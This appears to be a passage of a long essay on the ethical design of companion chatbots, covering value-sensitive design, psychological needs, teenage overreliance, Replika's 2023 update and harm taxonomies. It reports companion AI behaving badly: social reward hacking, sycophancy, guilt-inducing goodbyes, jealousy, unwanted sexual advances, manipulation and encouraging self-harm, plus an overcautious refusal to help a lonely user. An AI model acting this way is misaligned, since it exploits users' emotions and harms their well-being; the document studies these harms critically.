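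People tend to favour instant gratification, so even a well-informed user may fail to settle a conflict among her own values. Bergman and colleagues imagine a companion that always tells users what they most want to hear, even if this feeds an addiction. They ask whether it would need regulation like a drug, or whether people should judge for themselves. They suggest that well-chosen defaults can help by making the better choice easier without removing the alternative.

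Conflicts between groups are harder to resolve. If a companion chatbot comforts millions of people and harms a handful, a utilitarian, who weighs total benefit against total harm, may accept it, while someone who puts individual rights first may not. Bergman and colleagues do not choose between these views.

Bergman and colleagues also warn that estimates of risk depend on who makes them. Studies have found that white men often rate risks lower than other people do, so the make-up of a design team or survey sample can change the estimate. Values also shift over time, and nobody can check every possible reply before release. For these reasons, they define safety as the ability of developers, users and the technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values, rather than as the absence of risk.

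One framework for deciding whether and how to release a model has eight elements and is illustrated with two hypothetical cases. In the first, researchers publish a chatbot model for other researchers to build on. In the second, they also let the public try it in a small online demo.

| Element | What the team considers | Publishing the model | Running the demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Purpose, beneficiaries and other likely uses | Helps others reproduce the work, but someone may build a product on it | Gathers data with consent, or teaches the public about chatbots |
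| Audience | Who will have access, and what they understand | Mostly people with technical skills, in unknown numbers | General public, in numbers the team controls |
| Envisioned impact | Possible benefits and harms | Review of similar earlier work | The same, plus thought experiments such as a dystopian story |
| Impact investigation | How often the model misbehaves, and when | Human raters or automatic tests | Trial with a small group that resembles the audience |
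| Wider viewpoints | What outsiders think | Other researchers, potential users and advocacy groups | Trial users and experts who represent social groups |
| Policies | Limits that keep benefits and reduce harm | Restrictive licence, release on request or release in stages | Age limit, password, cap on users, power to withdraw access |
| Transparency | What users need to know | A model card, which describes intended uses and known problems | A short notice that this is a machine, with its risks and a way to report harm |
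| Feedback | How the team learns of problems and fixes them | A public page for reports that someone monitors | A way to report problems in the chat window |

The first case matters for companion chatbots because many companies build them on open-weight models. If researchers publish a model for their colleagues, a start-up may turn it into a virtual girlfriend. A licence can forbid this. Releasing the model only on request can make it less likely, but the researchers would have to read every request.

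The framework is more useful for finding problems than for deciding what to do about them. None of the eight elements sets a level of harm at which a team must not release a chatbot. A team could follow all eight, learn that its companion makes some users more isolated, disclose this in the notice and release the companion anyway. Bergman and colleagues also present their work as theoretical, so it provides no evidence that teams using the framework release safer chatbots.

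### An invented example: raising past confidences

A value dam gives a team a stopping rule. For example, a hypothetical company wants its chatbot to bring up things users have confided, without being asked. It might open a conversation with "In March you said you were afraid of your father. Has he been in touch?" The company surveys its stakeholders. Sixty per cent welcome the idea, 12% strongly oppose it and the rest have no strong view. A majority vote would approve the feature, but the company has set its dam at 10% strong opposition, so the feature is blocked.

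The team then interviews some of the objectors. One lost her husband last year and does not want to be reminded of him at work. Another talks to the chatbot aloud in a shared flat. The team makes the feature opt-in and lets users exclude subjects. Unless users switch the feature on, the chatbot waits for them to bring up anything they have confided. In a second survey, strong opposition falls to 3%, and the company releases the feature.

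The opt-in must be a real choice. Friedman and colleagues describe a model of informed consent in which people receive the relevant information, understand it, are competent to decide, and agree voluntarily and without undue effort. A switch labelled "Enhanced memory" would not meet this standard because few users would understand what they were agreeing to. The new default also has a drawback, since some of the 60% will never find the switch.

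If the company had set the dam at 15%, it would have released the original version. Among a million users like those surveyed, about 120,000 would have received reminders they strongly opposed. A 2% dam would have blocked even the opt-in version. The threshold sets how many people must object before they outweigh the majority. The company should choose it before the survey, because a manager who has already seen the 12% result can propose 15% to get the original version released.

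If only 200 people answered the survey, the margin of error on the 12% is about 4.5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below 10%. The company would need about 1,000 answers to narrow the margin to two points. In a study with 12 interviewees, a single objector is 8% of the sample, which is already within the range researchers have used for dams.

A more serious problem is that the dam depends on the share of all users who object. Suppose recently bereaved people make up 5% of users and every one of them strongly opposes the feature. If nobody else objects, opposition is only 5% and the feature passes. The company could apply the dam separately to each group at risk, which would protect the bereaved. But with enough groups, one of them will probably object to almost any feature, so the company would have to justify its choice of groups.

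Even the opt-in version doesn't get consent from everyone it affects. A user who switches it on consents for herself, but not for the sister whose divorce she has described to the chatbot. The sister is an indirect stakeholder, and the company has no easy way to ask for her consent.

### What people say they value

Research on a nursing-home robot suggests that the sister might well object. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked people at one home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments, walk them to the therapy room and chat on the way. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Interviewees first answered open questions about each of the robot's tasks, then chose the three most important of 14 values printed on cards and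 explained their choices. The researchers also ran two focus groups. In one, residents watched a real robot demonstrate parts of the task.

The participants' answers yielded 22 values, eight of which were not on the cards. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality (respect for each person's needs and preferences), trust and safety. Autonomy ranked much lower. Yet every group agreed that a resident's decision to refuse therapy should stand, though most wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. A designer who had only counted mentions would have underrated autonomy. The agreement had limits, however, as one caregiver thought that staff should stop some residents from walking back alone because those residents could not judge the danger.

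Participants wanted the robot to talk to residents about their own lives, and residents seemed willing to let it know about their hobbies and former jobs. But all three relatives disliked the idea of giving it information about the family. One caregiver wanted the robot to avoid discussing family and health in the hallway, where others could hear. One bystander would accept a robot that used what she had told it herself, but not facts someone else had entered. Her distinction is close to privacy as contextual integrity, and a survey that asked only whether people "value privacy" would not have revealed it.

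This was a small study of a robot escort, and most participants had to imagine it in use. People might feel differently about a chatbot they had confided in for a year. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, studied people with that kind of experience by analysing 14,081 posts and comments from Replika's Reddit community. These were written between March 2017 and the start of 2021, before most modern language models. They reasoned that users' complaints about faults reveal what they had expected of the relationship.

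The researchers sorted the posts using 321 keywords and phrases developed with the AI model Claude, and combined the counts with their own reading. Some posts fell into more than one category. A program scored how positive or negative the language was.

| Category | Posts | Share of the 14,081 | Example keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate language | 7,032 | 49.9% | "i love", "best friend" |
| Functional errors | 3,126 | 22% | "crash", "not working" |
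| Language errors | 2,868 | 20.4% | "scripted", "nonsense" |
| Failures to understand context | 1,800 | 13% | "forgot", "no memory" |
| Lost progress | 866 | 6.1% | "reset", "memories gone" |

Vidler and Middleweek treat the first figure as evidence that the community was built around relationships. But a post could be included in the set for its intimate language alone, so the figure partly reflects how they selected posts. Their counts imply that about 8,000 posts mentioned a fault, and 976 of these, or 12%, also contained intimate language. The whole collection held about 158,000 posts and comments.

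The keyword matching was also crude. The program matched strings of letters even inside other words, so "erp", short for erotic role-play, would also match "interpret". "I love" could refer to a Replika or to a new hairstyle in the app, and "relationship" to a level in the app's points system. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check the program's sorting against a sample sorted by people.

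They also note that posts that mentioned a fault and used intimate language scored slightly more positive than posts that only mentioned a fault, and take this as a sign of love mixed with grief. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program counts "love" as a positive word.

Vidler and Middleweek's account of a December 2020 update is more persuasive. Posts tripled in the weeks after it, and they describe users mourning companions that had lost their shared history. To protect users' anonymity, the researchers quoted no identifiable posts, so readers cannot judge the tone for themselves. But the account fits what Lee and colleagues later heard from people whose chatbot partners had changed with a new model.

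Lost progress was the rarest complaint, but Vidler and Middleweek consider it perhaps the most painful. They therefore propose that developers rank faults by how much they matter to users emotionally rather than by the number of reports, which would put login problems first. They also want companies to check repeatedly that users know what the system keeps and still agree to it, and to give notice and support before changing a companion.

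Neither study followed the values through to a finished product. Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024) address that step in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*. They argue that workshops about values often produce results that engineers cannot use. Their toolkit contains a guidebook, large worksheets, information sheets and blank cards, which a development team and its stakeholders use to carry out three activities. Each activity produces a record of the stakeholders' values that also guides the engineers. The team then builds a prototype from these records.

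Sadek and colleagues propose testing the toolkit by interviewing workshop participants and surveying the chatbot's intended users about the prototype. They found only one earlier study that explicitly assessed whether a product reflected the values behind it, and its researchers made that assessment themselves. Van de Poel likewise finds no good method for checking whether a design embodies the intended values. He knows of few projects that applied a value-sensitive approach to several values from start to finish and then evaluated the result. The evidence that value-sensitive design leads to better products is therefore still weak.

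### Criticisms and replies

The philosophical criticism is that the method does not tell designers which values are right. People can value bad things. Van de Poel's example is people who think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender. Most users might welcome a companion chatbot that agrees with everything they say, and a designer who looked only for flows would build one.

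Van de Poel replies that designers should ask whether there are good reasons to pursue each value stakeholders hold before accepting it, preferably by deliberating with others, and should stay open to values that nobody mentioned. He notes that other critics make the opposite complaint, that the method assumes universal values. He thinks people who disagree about morality should not have to commit to a single theory. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) supports a similar pluralism, on the grounds that different ethical theories draw attention to different aspects of a technology.

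This is a good defence against the demand for a single theory, but anyone who uses it must also accept that surveys and interviews cannot settle what a company ought to do. A designer who rejects the flattering chatbot despite its popularity needs a moral argument, which the five principles could supply. Value-sensitive design helps by showing whom a principle affects and what they could lose.

A second criticism is that the people who take part may not represent those most at risk. The participants in *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (2025) were academic researchers in mental health, and the study leaves asking people who have social anxiety to future work. Reddit's Replika community consists largely of people attached enough to the app to post about it. A company that surveyed its registered adult users would miss the 13-year-old who lied about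 her age and the man who deleted the app after it frightened him.

Defenders can point out that the method requires designers to justify whom they leave out, which ordinary market research does not. Bergman and colleagues suggest consulting advocacy groups and experts. Van de Poel mentions Q-methodology, a technique for finding the different perspectives people hold on an issue, which makes a team less likely to overlook a view because few people share it. These measures help, but consulting an expert on adolescents does not replace consulting adolescents themselves. Van de Poel also warns that if stakeholders negotiate a compromise, the most powerful may get their way.

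The third criticism is that companies may ignore the results. Wambsganss, Höch and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Design of Conversational Agents*, doubted that designers gave ethics enough consideration when money was mostly driving the spread of chatbots. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, wrote that designers often rely on intuition, the organisation's priorities or technical feasibility, and consider ethics only once changes have become expensive.

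One response is to make the method easier to use. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues created 24 cards that prompt designers to think about values and possible harms while they are still sketching ideas. Thirty designers tried a first version on a separate website. They liked the content but found it awkward to leave their usual software, so the researchers rebuilt the cards inside a popular design program and studied 12 designers using them. These designers said the cards were clear and helped them anticipate harms. The study did not test whether any product became safer.

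Friedman and colleagues' motto is "progress, not perfection". They hope that human values will eventually become an ordinary standard of good design, alongside reliability and efficiency, so that people can call a designer who neglects them negligent. Until then, the method is as hard to enforce as a code of ethics. Requiring companies to publish their thresholds and survey results would help, because outsiders could then see when a company had overruled a value dam, which is a strong objection from even a small number of stakeholders.

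## Designing for psychological needs and good relationships

A value dam can block a feature that some people strongly oppose, but a companion chatbot can also do harm through replies that nobody would oppose. Suppose it takes a user's side in every quarrel he describes. Each reply is kind and would pass any list of permitted outputs, but after a year he may have stopped asking whether he was ever in the wrong. Some writers therefore judge a companion by how the relationship affects a person's life. They draw on psychology for an account of what people need, and mostly on ethics for an account of what makes a relationship good.

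### Three needs and six spheres

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory, which holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* (2021) defines autonomy as the need to act willingly and endorse what one does, and competence as the need to feel effective and master things. Relatedness is the need to belong, to feel cared for and to contribute to others. The theory assumes that people function well only if they can satisfy all three.

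A chatbot can make users feel cared for, but it has no needs of its own, so they can only seem to contribute to its life. *Satisfied or Frustrated?*, a study of digital health technology for people with chronic illnesses, notes that social interaction can satisfy or frustrate the need for relatedness. A company therefore cannot measure relatedness by counting messages.

*Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (2018) applied the theory to technology in a model called METUX, short for Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience. It drew partly on earlier video game research showing that satisfying the three needs during play predicts enjoyment and continued playing. This gives companies a commercial reason to satisfy the needs, but it also calls for caution, because a game can make someone feel capable and connected for six hours a night while they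 lose touch with their friends.

METUX helps designers notice this by separating six spheres in which technology affects people's needs. In Shevlin's summary, these are adoption (why someone starts using a product), interface (how they operate it), task (the specific activities it supports), behaviour (the wider goals those activities serve), the user's life as a whole, and society.

Shevlin crosses the six spheres with the three needs to make a grid of 18 aims for companion design. He calls it a simple proof of concept, and some aims fit their cells loosely. For example, he puts informed choice about adopting a companion under relatedness, although it seems to belong under autonomy. The grid is still useful as a list of places to check for problems.

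### A daily check-in

Suppose a company has its companion send each user a message at eight every evening, asking how the day went. The table lists one of Shevlin's aims from each sphere, with invented examples of how the check-in could serve or defeat it.

| Sphere | Aim and need | Check-in serves the aim | Check-in defeats the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Nobody feels coerced into using the product (autonomy) | The user turns it on after reading what it does | It comes switched on, and he must opt out |
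| Interface | Users control their interactions (autonomy) | He picks the hour and can mute it with one tap | The mute setting is three menus deep |
| Task | Conversations build social skills (competence) | He rehearses an apology to a colleague | The companion tells him the colleague was wrong |
| Behaviour | Users balance AI and human company (relatedness) | It reminds him to ring his sister | It arrives at the hour when he used to ring her |
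| Life | Users avoid emotional dependence (autonomy) | It helps him through a bad month, and then he needs it less | He cannot sleep until it has come |
| Society | Human communities stay connected (relatedness) | Many lonely people gain the confidence to go out | Many people stay in to chat |

A chatbot's check-in message can make a user feel listened to, which satisfies his need for relatedness in the task sphere, and also replace his call to his sister, which frustrates that need in the behaviour sphere. A company that only asked users to rate each check-in would not find out about the replaced call.

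To test whether a chatbot's check-in messages reduce users' contact with friends and family, the company could turn the messages on for a random half of the users who want them and ask both halves each month how often they have spoken to friends and family. If contact falls only among those who receive the messages, the company should change them, for example by sending them weekly or stopping after two go unanswered.

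*Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* gives some support for measuring needs by sphere. Need satisfaction in the interface and task spheres predicted students' engagement, learning and well-being. But a university course has an end date and a purpose outside the software, and a companion may have neither. Good scores in these two spheres are therefore weaker evidence that a companion is good for someone's life.

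### When the relationship changes the user

Even a well-chosen survey can mislead if the companion has changed the person who answers it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. In a long relationship, the companion influences both what users want and how they judge whether they are getting it. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, has usually assumed that people's goals are stable and exist before they meet the system. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with human goals while taking into account how the user and the system influence each other.

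Kirk and colleagues expect people to feel that they are in a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, a replacement would not be the same, and past conversations shape later ones. Saved memories and personalised replies strengthen all three conditions. The user's perception is enough to affect their behaviour and well-being, so whether the chatbot feels anything is largely irrelevant here.

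They call the main danger social reward hacking. In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way the designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. A companion chatbot engages in social reward hacking when it uses emotional cues to get longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. The guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded fit this description, as does sycophancy, which can arise from training on people's ratings without anyone intending it.

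Kirk and colleagues connect each of the three needs to a dilemma:

- **Competence:** A companion that writes a user's difficult email for him helps him today, but one that makes him draft it first may help him more in the long run.
- **Autonomy:** People change their minds under the influence of those they are close to, and it is hard to distinguish this from undue influence by a chatbot.
- **Relatedness:** A companion can relieve loneliness and also make human company, with its compromises and conflicts, harder to tolerate.

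They leave these dilemmas unresolved but propose tools that would help users recognise patterns they would reject if they were aware of them. A companion app could, for instance, show a user that he now chats for three hours a night and mentions his friends half as often as he did in spring, so that he can decide whether he minds.

### Standards for a good relationship

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) draws standards for AI assistants in general from the ethics of human relationships. It sets only minimum conditions, so that people remain free to decide what kind of relationship they want. It pairs four values with the risks they rule out: causing direct emotional or physical harm (benefit), stunting a user's personal growth (flourishing), exploiting emotional dependence (autonomy), and letting people come to rely on a product without a commitment to meet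 their needs (care).

Benefit and flourishing differ mainly in timescale. A companion that always takes the user's side may benefit them every evening and still stop them from growing. Manzini and colleagues want products to support people who wish to use AI for self-improvement, though they do not think everyone must.

They advise developers not to create dependence deliberately, for example by having the chatbot say that it missed the user, and to test for unintended dependence too. By this standard, the check-in could ask "How did the interview go?" but should not say "I was worried when you didn't write." They also suggest learning from therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance.

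They also point out that the developer is a third party to the relationship. A manipulative friend can be hurt by the other person's anger or loss of respect, but a chatbot has no feelings to hurt. The company behind it can change or withdraw the product and suffer much less than the user does.

The right standard may also depend on the kind of relationship. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine a user who says he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss his personal life and he should look for help elsewhere. This may be a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it looks like a serious fault in a mental health app. A list of permitted outputs would have to specify the chatbot's role to separate these cases.

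Earp and colleagues describe relationships by four functions. Care means helping someone because they need it, while transaction means keeping track of what each side gives and receives. Hierarchy gives one side authority, and mating covers sex and romantic partnership. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), by Reinecke, Earp and three co-authors, reports that Americans expect siblings to show strong care, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating. In earlier research, such profiles predicted people's moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. The paper adds that principles such as privacy mean different things in different relationships. For example, a friend may remember a confidence for years, but a work assistant should not ask for one.

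An AI friend may not need to behave exactly like a human one. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults about seven kinds of relationship, either between two humans or between a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants often resisted applying norms of care and mating to relationships with the AI. They also wanted humans to keep at least equal authority in nearly every role, even when the AI was the teacher and the human the student.

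The participants were imagining a world ten years away, so their answers may not match those of people who already have a companion. The survey also records what people find appropriate, and they could be wrong about that. But it gives designers a reason not to assume that the norms of friendship apply unchanged to chatbots. If a companion also tutors and flirts, the company must also decide which norms apply when the user moves from one role to another.

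### A duty of care

Manzini and colleagues take their value of care from care ethics, a tradition that starts from people's dependence on one another. Carers have power over those they look after, so they must be attentive and responsive and understand the particular person's situation. The company that runs a chatbot can take on a carer's responsibilities, even though the chatbot itself cannot feel concern.

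In an article on mental health companions and EU law, Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that a companion creates a relational duty rather than a doctor's traditional duty of care. The article's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026). In Wu's view, a user's serious need triggers the duty, and several parties share it, but the company operating the app bears most of it. If need is the trigger, a company presumably cannot escape the duty by describing its product as entertainment.

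Wu finds three mismatches between EU law and companion chatbots. The law protects individual rights, but much of the harm arises within a relationship. It treats vulnerability as fixed, though a user can become vulnerable through using the product. It also regulates companions as products, though they need continuing oversight. A healthy adult who signs up out of curiosity illustrates the second and third mismatches. She may belong to no protected group on the first day but depend on the app a year later, long after any check made before release. Wu would keep existing law and use the duty of care to interpret its open-ended safety standards and fundamental rights.

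Manzini and colleagues say developers should take steps to protect users if a service has to close, but the operator may have run out of money by then. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News, and warned users that the platform would close if no workable bid arrived. Protective steps would need funding in advance to be of use in a bankruptcy.

### Teenagers and the CARE framework

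The best-developed design proposal for teenagers comes from Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*. They searched Character.AI's Reddit community for posts written between January 2023 and April 2025, using terms such as "addict", "attach" and "unhealthy". A language model picked out posts by people who appeared to be 13 to 17, and the researchers removed irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 318 posts from 291 accounts.

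They compared the posts with six signs of behavioural addiction: conflict, salience (the activity dominates a person's life), withdrawal, tolerance, relapse and mood modification. Conflict was the most common. In 18.9% of posts, teenagers were frustrated that they could not cut down, and in 12.6% they put the app before everything else. Some described lost sleep, falling grades and neglected friends. New friends, partners or activities led to less use in 5.7% of posts, which suggests the chatbot had been meeting a need that people could also meet.

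Namvarpour and colleagues turned these findings into four principles, whose initials spell CARE.

| Principle | Evidence from the posts | Advice to designers |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive needs | 12.3% used the app to cope with distress, 2.5% for entertainment | Expect users to bring serious problems to a product sold as fun, and involve teenagers and mental health experts from the start |
| Attachment-awareness | 13.5% felt attached to a bot, and some had created substitute parents | Do not assume that every user has supportive people to turn to, or answer a bid for closeness with a stock refusal |
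| Respectful empathy | Some felt guilt or grief towards a bot | Be supportive without pretending to be human, for example by pointing out the user's own progress |
| Ease of exit | 11% asked how to quit, and 4.7% had quit and come back | Offer natural stopping points, saved conversations and optional support from peers |

The last principle is that users should be able to leave by choice, whether for an evening or for good. Some teenagers described deleted or restricted characters in the language of bereavement, and others were distressed when Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

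The percentages cannot show how common overreliance is, because the researchers searched for people who were worried about it. One researcher coded the posts, though the team discussed the coding. The study shows what some teenagers struggle with, and the CARE principles are reasonable responses, but the researchers did not test the framework on a product.

A larger study supports some of the concerns. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) filtered 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. The model agreed with the reference labels on 91% of 1,000 test posts, but it could not verify anyone's age.

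The researchers grouped the quotations into seven overlapping themes. The largest, with 1,730 posts, covered guilt, stigma, trouble at school and loss of control. The next, with 1,553, covered the appeal of a listener who is always available. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat and realised that their assigned gender did not fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then confessed their feelings to a crush. These gains in competence and autonomy carried over into life outside the app.

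Other users said their characters seemed upset when told the user would be away. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it was not real. Another had a panic attack when they found the site down.

The study's title names three things that make such a relationship feel mutual: the chatbot responds now, remembers the past and seems to be someone. The advice on respectful empathy is to remember past conversations because this makes users feel valued, but it can also make the app harder to leave. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest letting users control what the chatbot remembers and take their data with them when they go.

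### Conflicting needs, hindsight and money

Judging a companion chatbot by how well it meets psychological needs is difficult when those needs conflict. A 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot at night gains autonomy, because she doesn't have to ask an adult's permission, but she may lose relatedness if she stops talking to her sister. Shevlin's grid does not include a way to weigh autonomy against relatedness.

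Defenders can reply that self-determination theory treats all three needs as necessary, so a surplus of one does not make up for a serious lack of another. A company could set a minimum for each need, as van de Poel suggests for values, and reject any design that pushes users below it. This would rule out the worst designs, but someone would still have to choose the minimums.

A deeper problem is that a user who feels satisfied today may regret the relationship later. One teenager in the first Reddit study quit after realising they had spent a whole summer talking to AI. A survey during that summer might have recorded the teenager as satisfied. The companion can also change the standard by which its user judges it. A user in the later study said the chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet the user's expectations. High satisfaction with a companion might therefore partly reflect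 a lower opinion of other people.

Companies can reduce this problem by recording things that depend less on a user's opinion of the companion, such as sleep, school attendance and time with friends. They can also ask users for their opinion again after a week away from the app. These later opinions can be inaccurate too, since a teenager who feels ashamed of having used a chatbot may forget that it helped him through a difficult period. Only trials lasting months could show whether these measures predict later well-being.

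A company should not decide by itself what is good for its users in the long run, and could instead ask each of them at the start what they want from the companion, then ask again every few months. A woman who wanted to practice conversation, for example, could then check whether she was talking to more people. The companion may change her goals, but she would at least have a record of what they were.

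The hardest objection is that a norm meant for friends may not fit a product that a company sells by subscription. Defenders can point out that therapists and nurses are paid and still owe their patients care. But companies that sell companion chatbots lack the institutions that Mittelstadt credits with making medical ethics work. A good therapist also tries to reach the point where the patient can stop coming, which for these companies would mean losing a subscriber.

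The objection is strongest against treating the user and the chatbot as friends with duties to each other, and weaker if only the company has duties. The company owes the user honesty, attention to serious needs and help with leaving. The user owes the chatbot nothing, not even an explanation for a week's absence. The company could test this by asking users, after a few months, whether they would feel guilty about not opening the app. If many say yes, it should find and remove the messages that caused the guilt, even if those users also say they love their companion.

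## Starting from harms

Harm-first analysis builds on designers' agreement about what to prevent. Designing for people's needs requires a company to take a view on what makes a life go well, and designers disagree about that. Two designers may disagree about whether a romance with a chatbot is a sad substitute for love or a pleasure like any other, but both would object if the chatbot encouraged a lonely teenager to kill himself.

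People agree less about some harms than about others. Knox and colleagues count death and deception among the basic harms, but also reduced connection with the physical world and unequal well-being. A man who enjoys spending his evenings online may deny that losing touch with the physical world harms him, and philosophers dispute whether inequality is bad in itself. A list of harms therefore depends on some view of the good, although almost nobody disputes that view for the gravest harms.

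### Maps from causes to harms

Knox and colleagues draw causal maps with three columns. The middle column holds a trait of the companion, such as jealousy. Arrows lead from a list of eight common causes to the trait, and from the trait to a list of 11 harms.

Some causes are commercial. The company wants revenue, works on short product cycles, or optimises the chatbot for the wrong target, such as time spent in the app. Others are technical. Companions are digital, and their training data contains many depictions of jealous lovers. Designers may also try to make a companion believable as someone with feelings, or give users what they want now even when they wish they didn't want it, like handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. Society also has no settled norms for relationships with AI.

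The nine researchers, from fields including computer science, law and English, looked for the traits in real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction. They kept any trait they judged plausibly harmful, then analysed four in detail and discussed 14 others briefly.

### A relationship with no natural end

Human relationships end when people move away, fall out or die, but a companion chatbot can continue for as long as a company runs it. One Replika user wrote on Reddit that they had realised the companion's existence depended on their conversations. The user, who had not spoken to the companion for about a day, wanted to be sure she would be all right if the conversations ever had to stop.

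The map lists five causes of this trait. Software does not age. A company that sells subscriptions gains from customers who never leave. A team on a short product cycle may never test what a relationship is like in its third year. A user may want the companion to stay forever and also want to depend on it less. No accepted norm requires the company to offer a good way to end the relationship.

A user who feels obliged to keep a companion chatbot company loses some autonomy, along with the time and subscription fees he spends on it. If he stays home to do so, he also sees less of other people. All of this may make him less happy.

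A designer could intervene at each arrow. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could become more independent over time, or that its story could end. Some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, found a partner and left home once their owners had raised them successfully. Others died of neglect, which upset the children who owned them.

The researchers concede that losing a person may hurt more than having a companion that never leaves. Under their definition, though, a companion harms its user if even one realistic alternative design would have left the user better off.

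They imagine a companion that desires a dignified termination once it no longer has a purpose. This seems risky and at odds with their advice not to arouse users' protective instincts. Someone who feels guilty about not messaging for a day would probably not cope well with a companion that asks to be ended. It would be safer for the chatbot to explain that nothing happens to it between conversations, and leave the user to decide when to stop.

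The other three traits that they analyse in detail are as follows.

| Trait | Example | Possible harms | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to product closure or change | Some ChatGPT users mourned when OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o in its main interface | Grief, wasted time and money, possibly suicide | A plan for closure, published at launch, with insurance to keep the service running |
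| High attachment anxiety (neediness and jealousy) | Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married reporter that he did not love his wife | Lost autonomy, isolation, stress | A companion that is glad when the user sees friends |
| Tendency to make users protective | Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, sought a lawyer for the chatbot LaMDA and lost his job | Guilt, resources diverted from people, refusal to shut down a dangerous system | No displays of fear or suffering, unless they serve a clear benefit |

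Knox and colleagues call their maps of these links speculative and did not test them, though they cite evidence where it exists. The maps are also little help in deciding which cause to tackle first, because commercial incentives and the lack of norms appear among the causes of all four traits, and attachment anxiety has all eight causes. To find out which links matter, a company would have to change one cause at a time and measure the result.

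### Replika's change in 2023

Replika provides some of the best evidence on sudden product change. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to their old companions.

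The company had good reason to act, because the feature was harming people too. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes complaints that Replika made uninvited sexual advances and often failed to stop even when users said they were minors.

De Freitas and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same period in 2022 and by four points around a different Replika update in June 2023. The season or a general dislike of updates is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

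*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. If these are shares of the same collection, there were about four such posts before the change and about 63 after it. The posts are good evidence that the change distressed people, but not of how many users became ill, since angry and unhappy users had the most reason to post.

The distress seems to differ from annoyance at losing a useful product. In a survey of 120 Replika users, De Freitas and colleagues found that people expected to be equally disappointed at losing Replika or their favourite app, at 75 on a 100-point scale. But they expected to mourn Replika more than the app, and the only thing they expected to mourn more was a pet. Vidler and Middleweek concluded that even ordinary bugs hurt Replika's users emotionally and made them feel less close to their companions.

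Under Knox and colleagues' definition of harm, one relevant comparison is with a more careful removal. The company could have blocked minors and made the chatbot stop when a user refused an advance, then warned adults about any further change and let them choose whether to accept it. De Freitas and colleagues expected that a chance to restore the old companion would reduce users' sense of loss. Replika offered this to its earlier users, but only after seven weeks.

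### Harmful behaviour in real conversations

The causal maps rest largely on what the researchers found plausible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, started instead from what Replika had said. They downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from Replika's main Reddit community and extracted the text from users' screenshots, which gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users.

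The researchers began with categories from general lists of AI harms, such as financial loss. These didn't cover chatbots that cheated on their users or tried to control them, so the researchers borrowed categories from studies of human relationships. They also switched from listing the effects on users to listing what the chatbot did. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o classified the rest.

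| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Behaviours included | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts (10%), physical aggression (8%) | Approves of hitting a brother with a belt |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) | Changes the subject when a user says his or her daughter was bullied |
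| False or misleading information | 18.7% | – | Thinks the French Open is a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinions (3%) | Calls the user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) | Encourages a user who plans to die the next day |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | – | Seems to know what the user is wearing |

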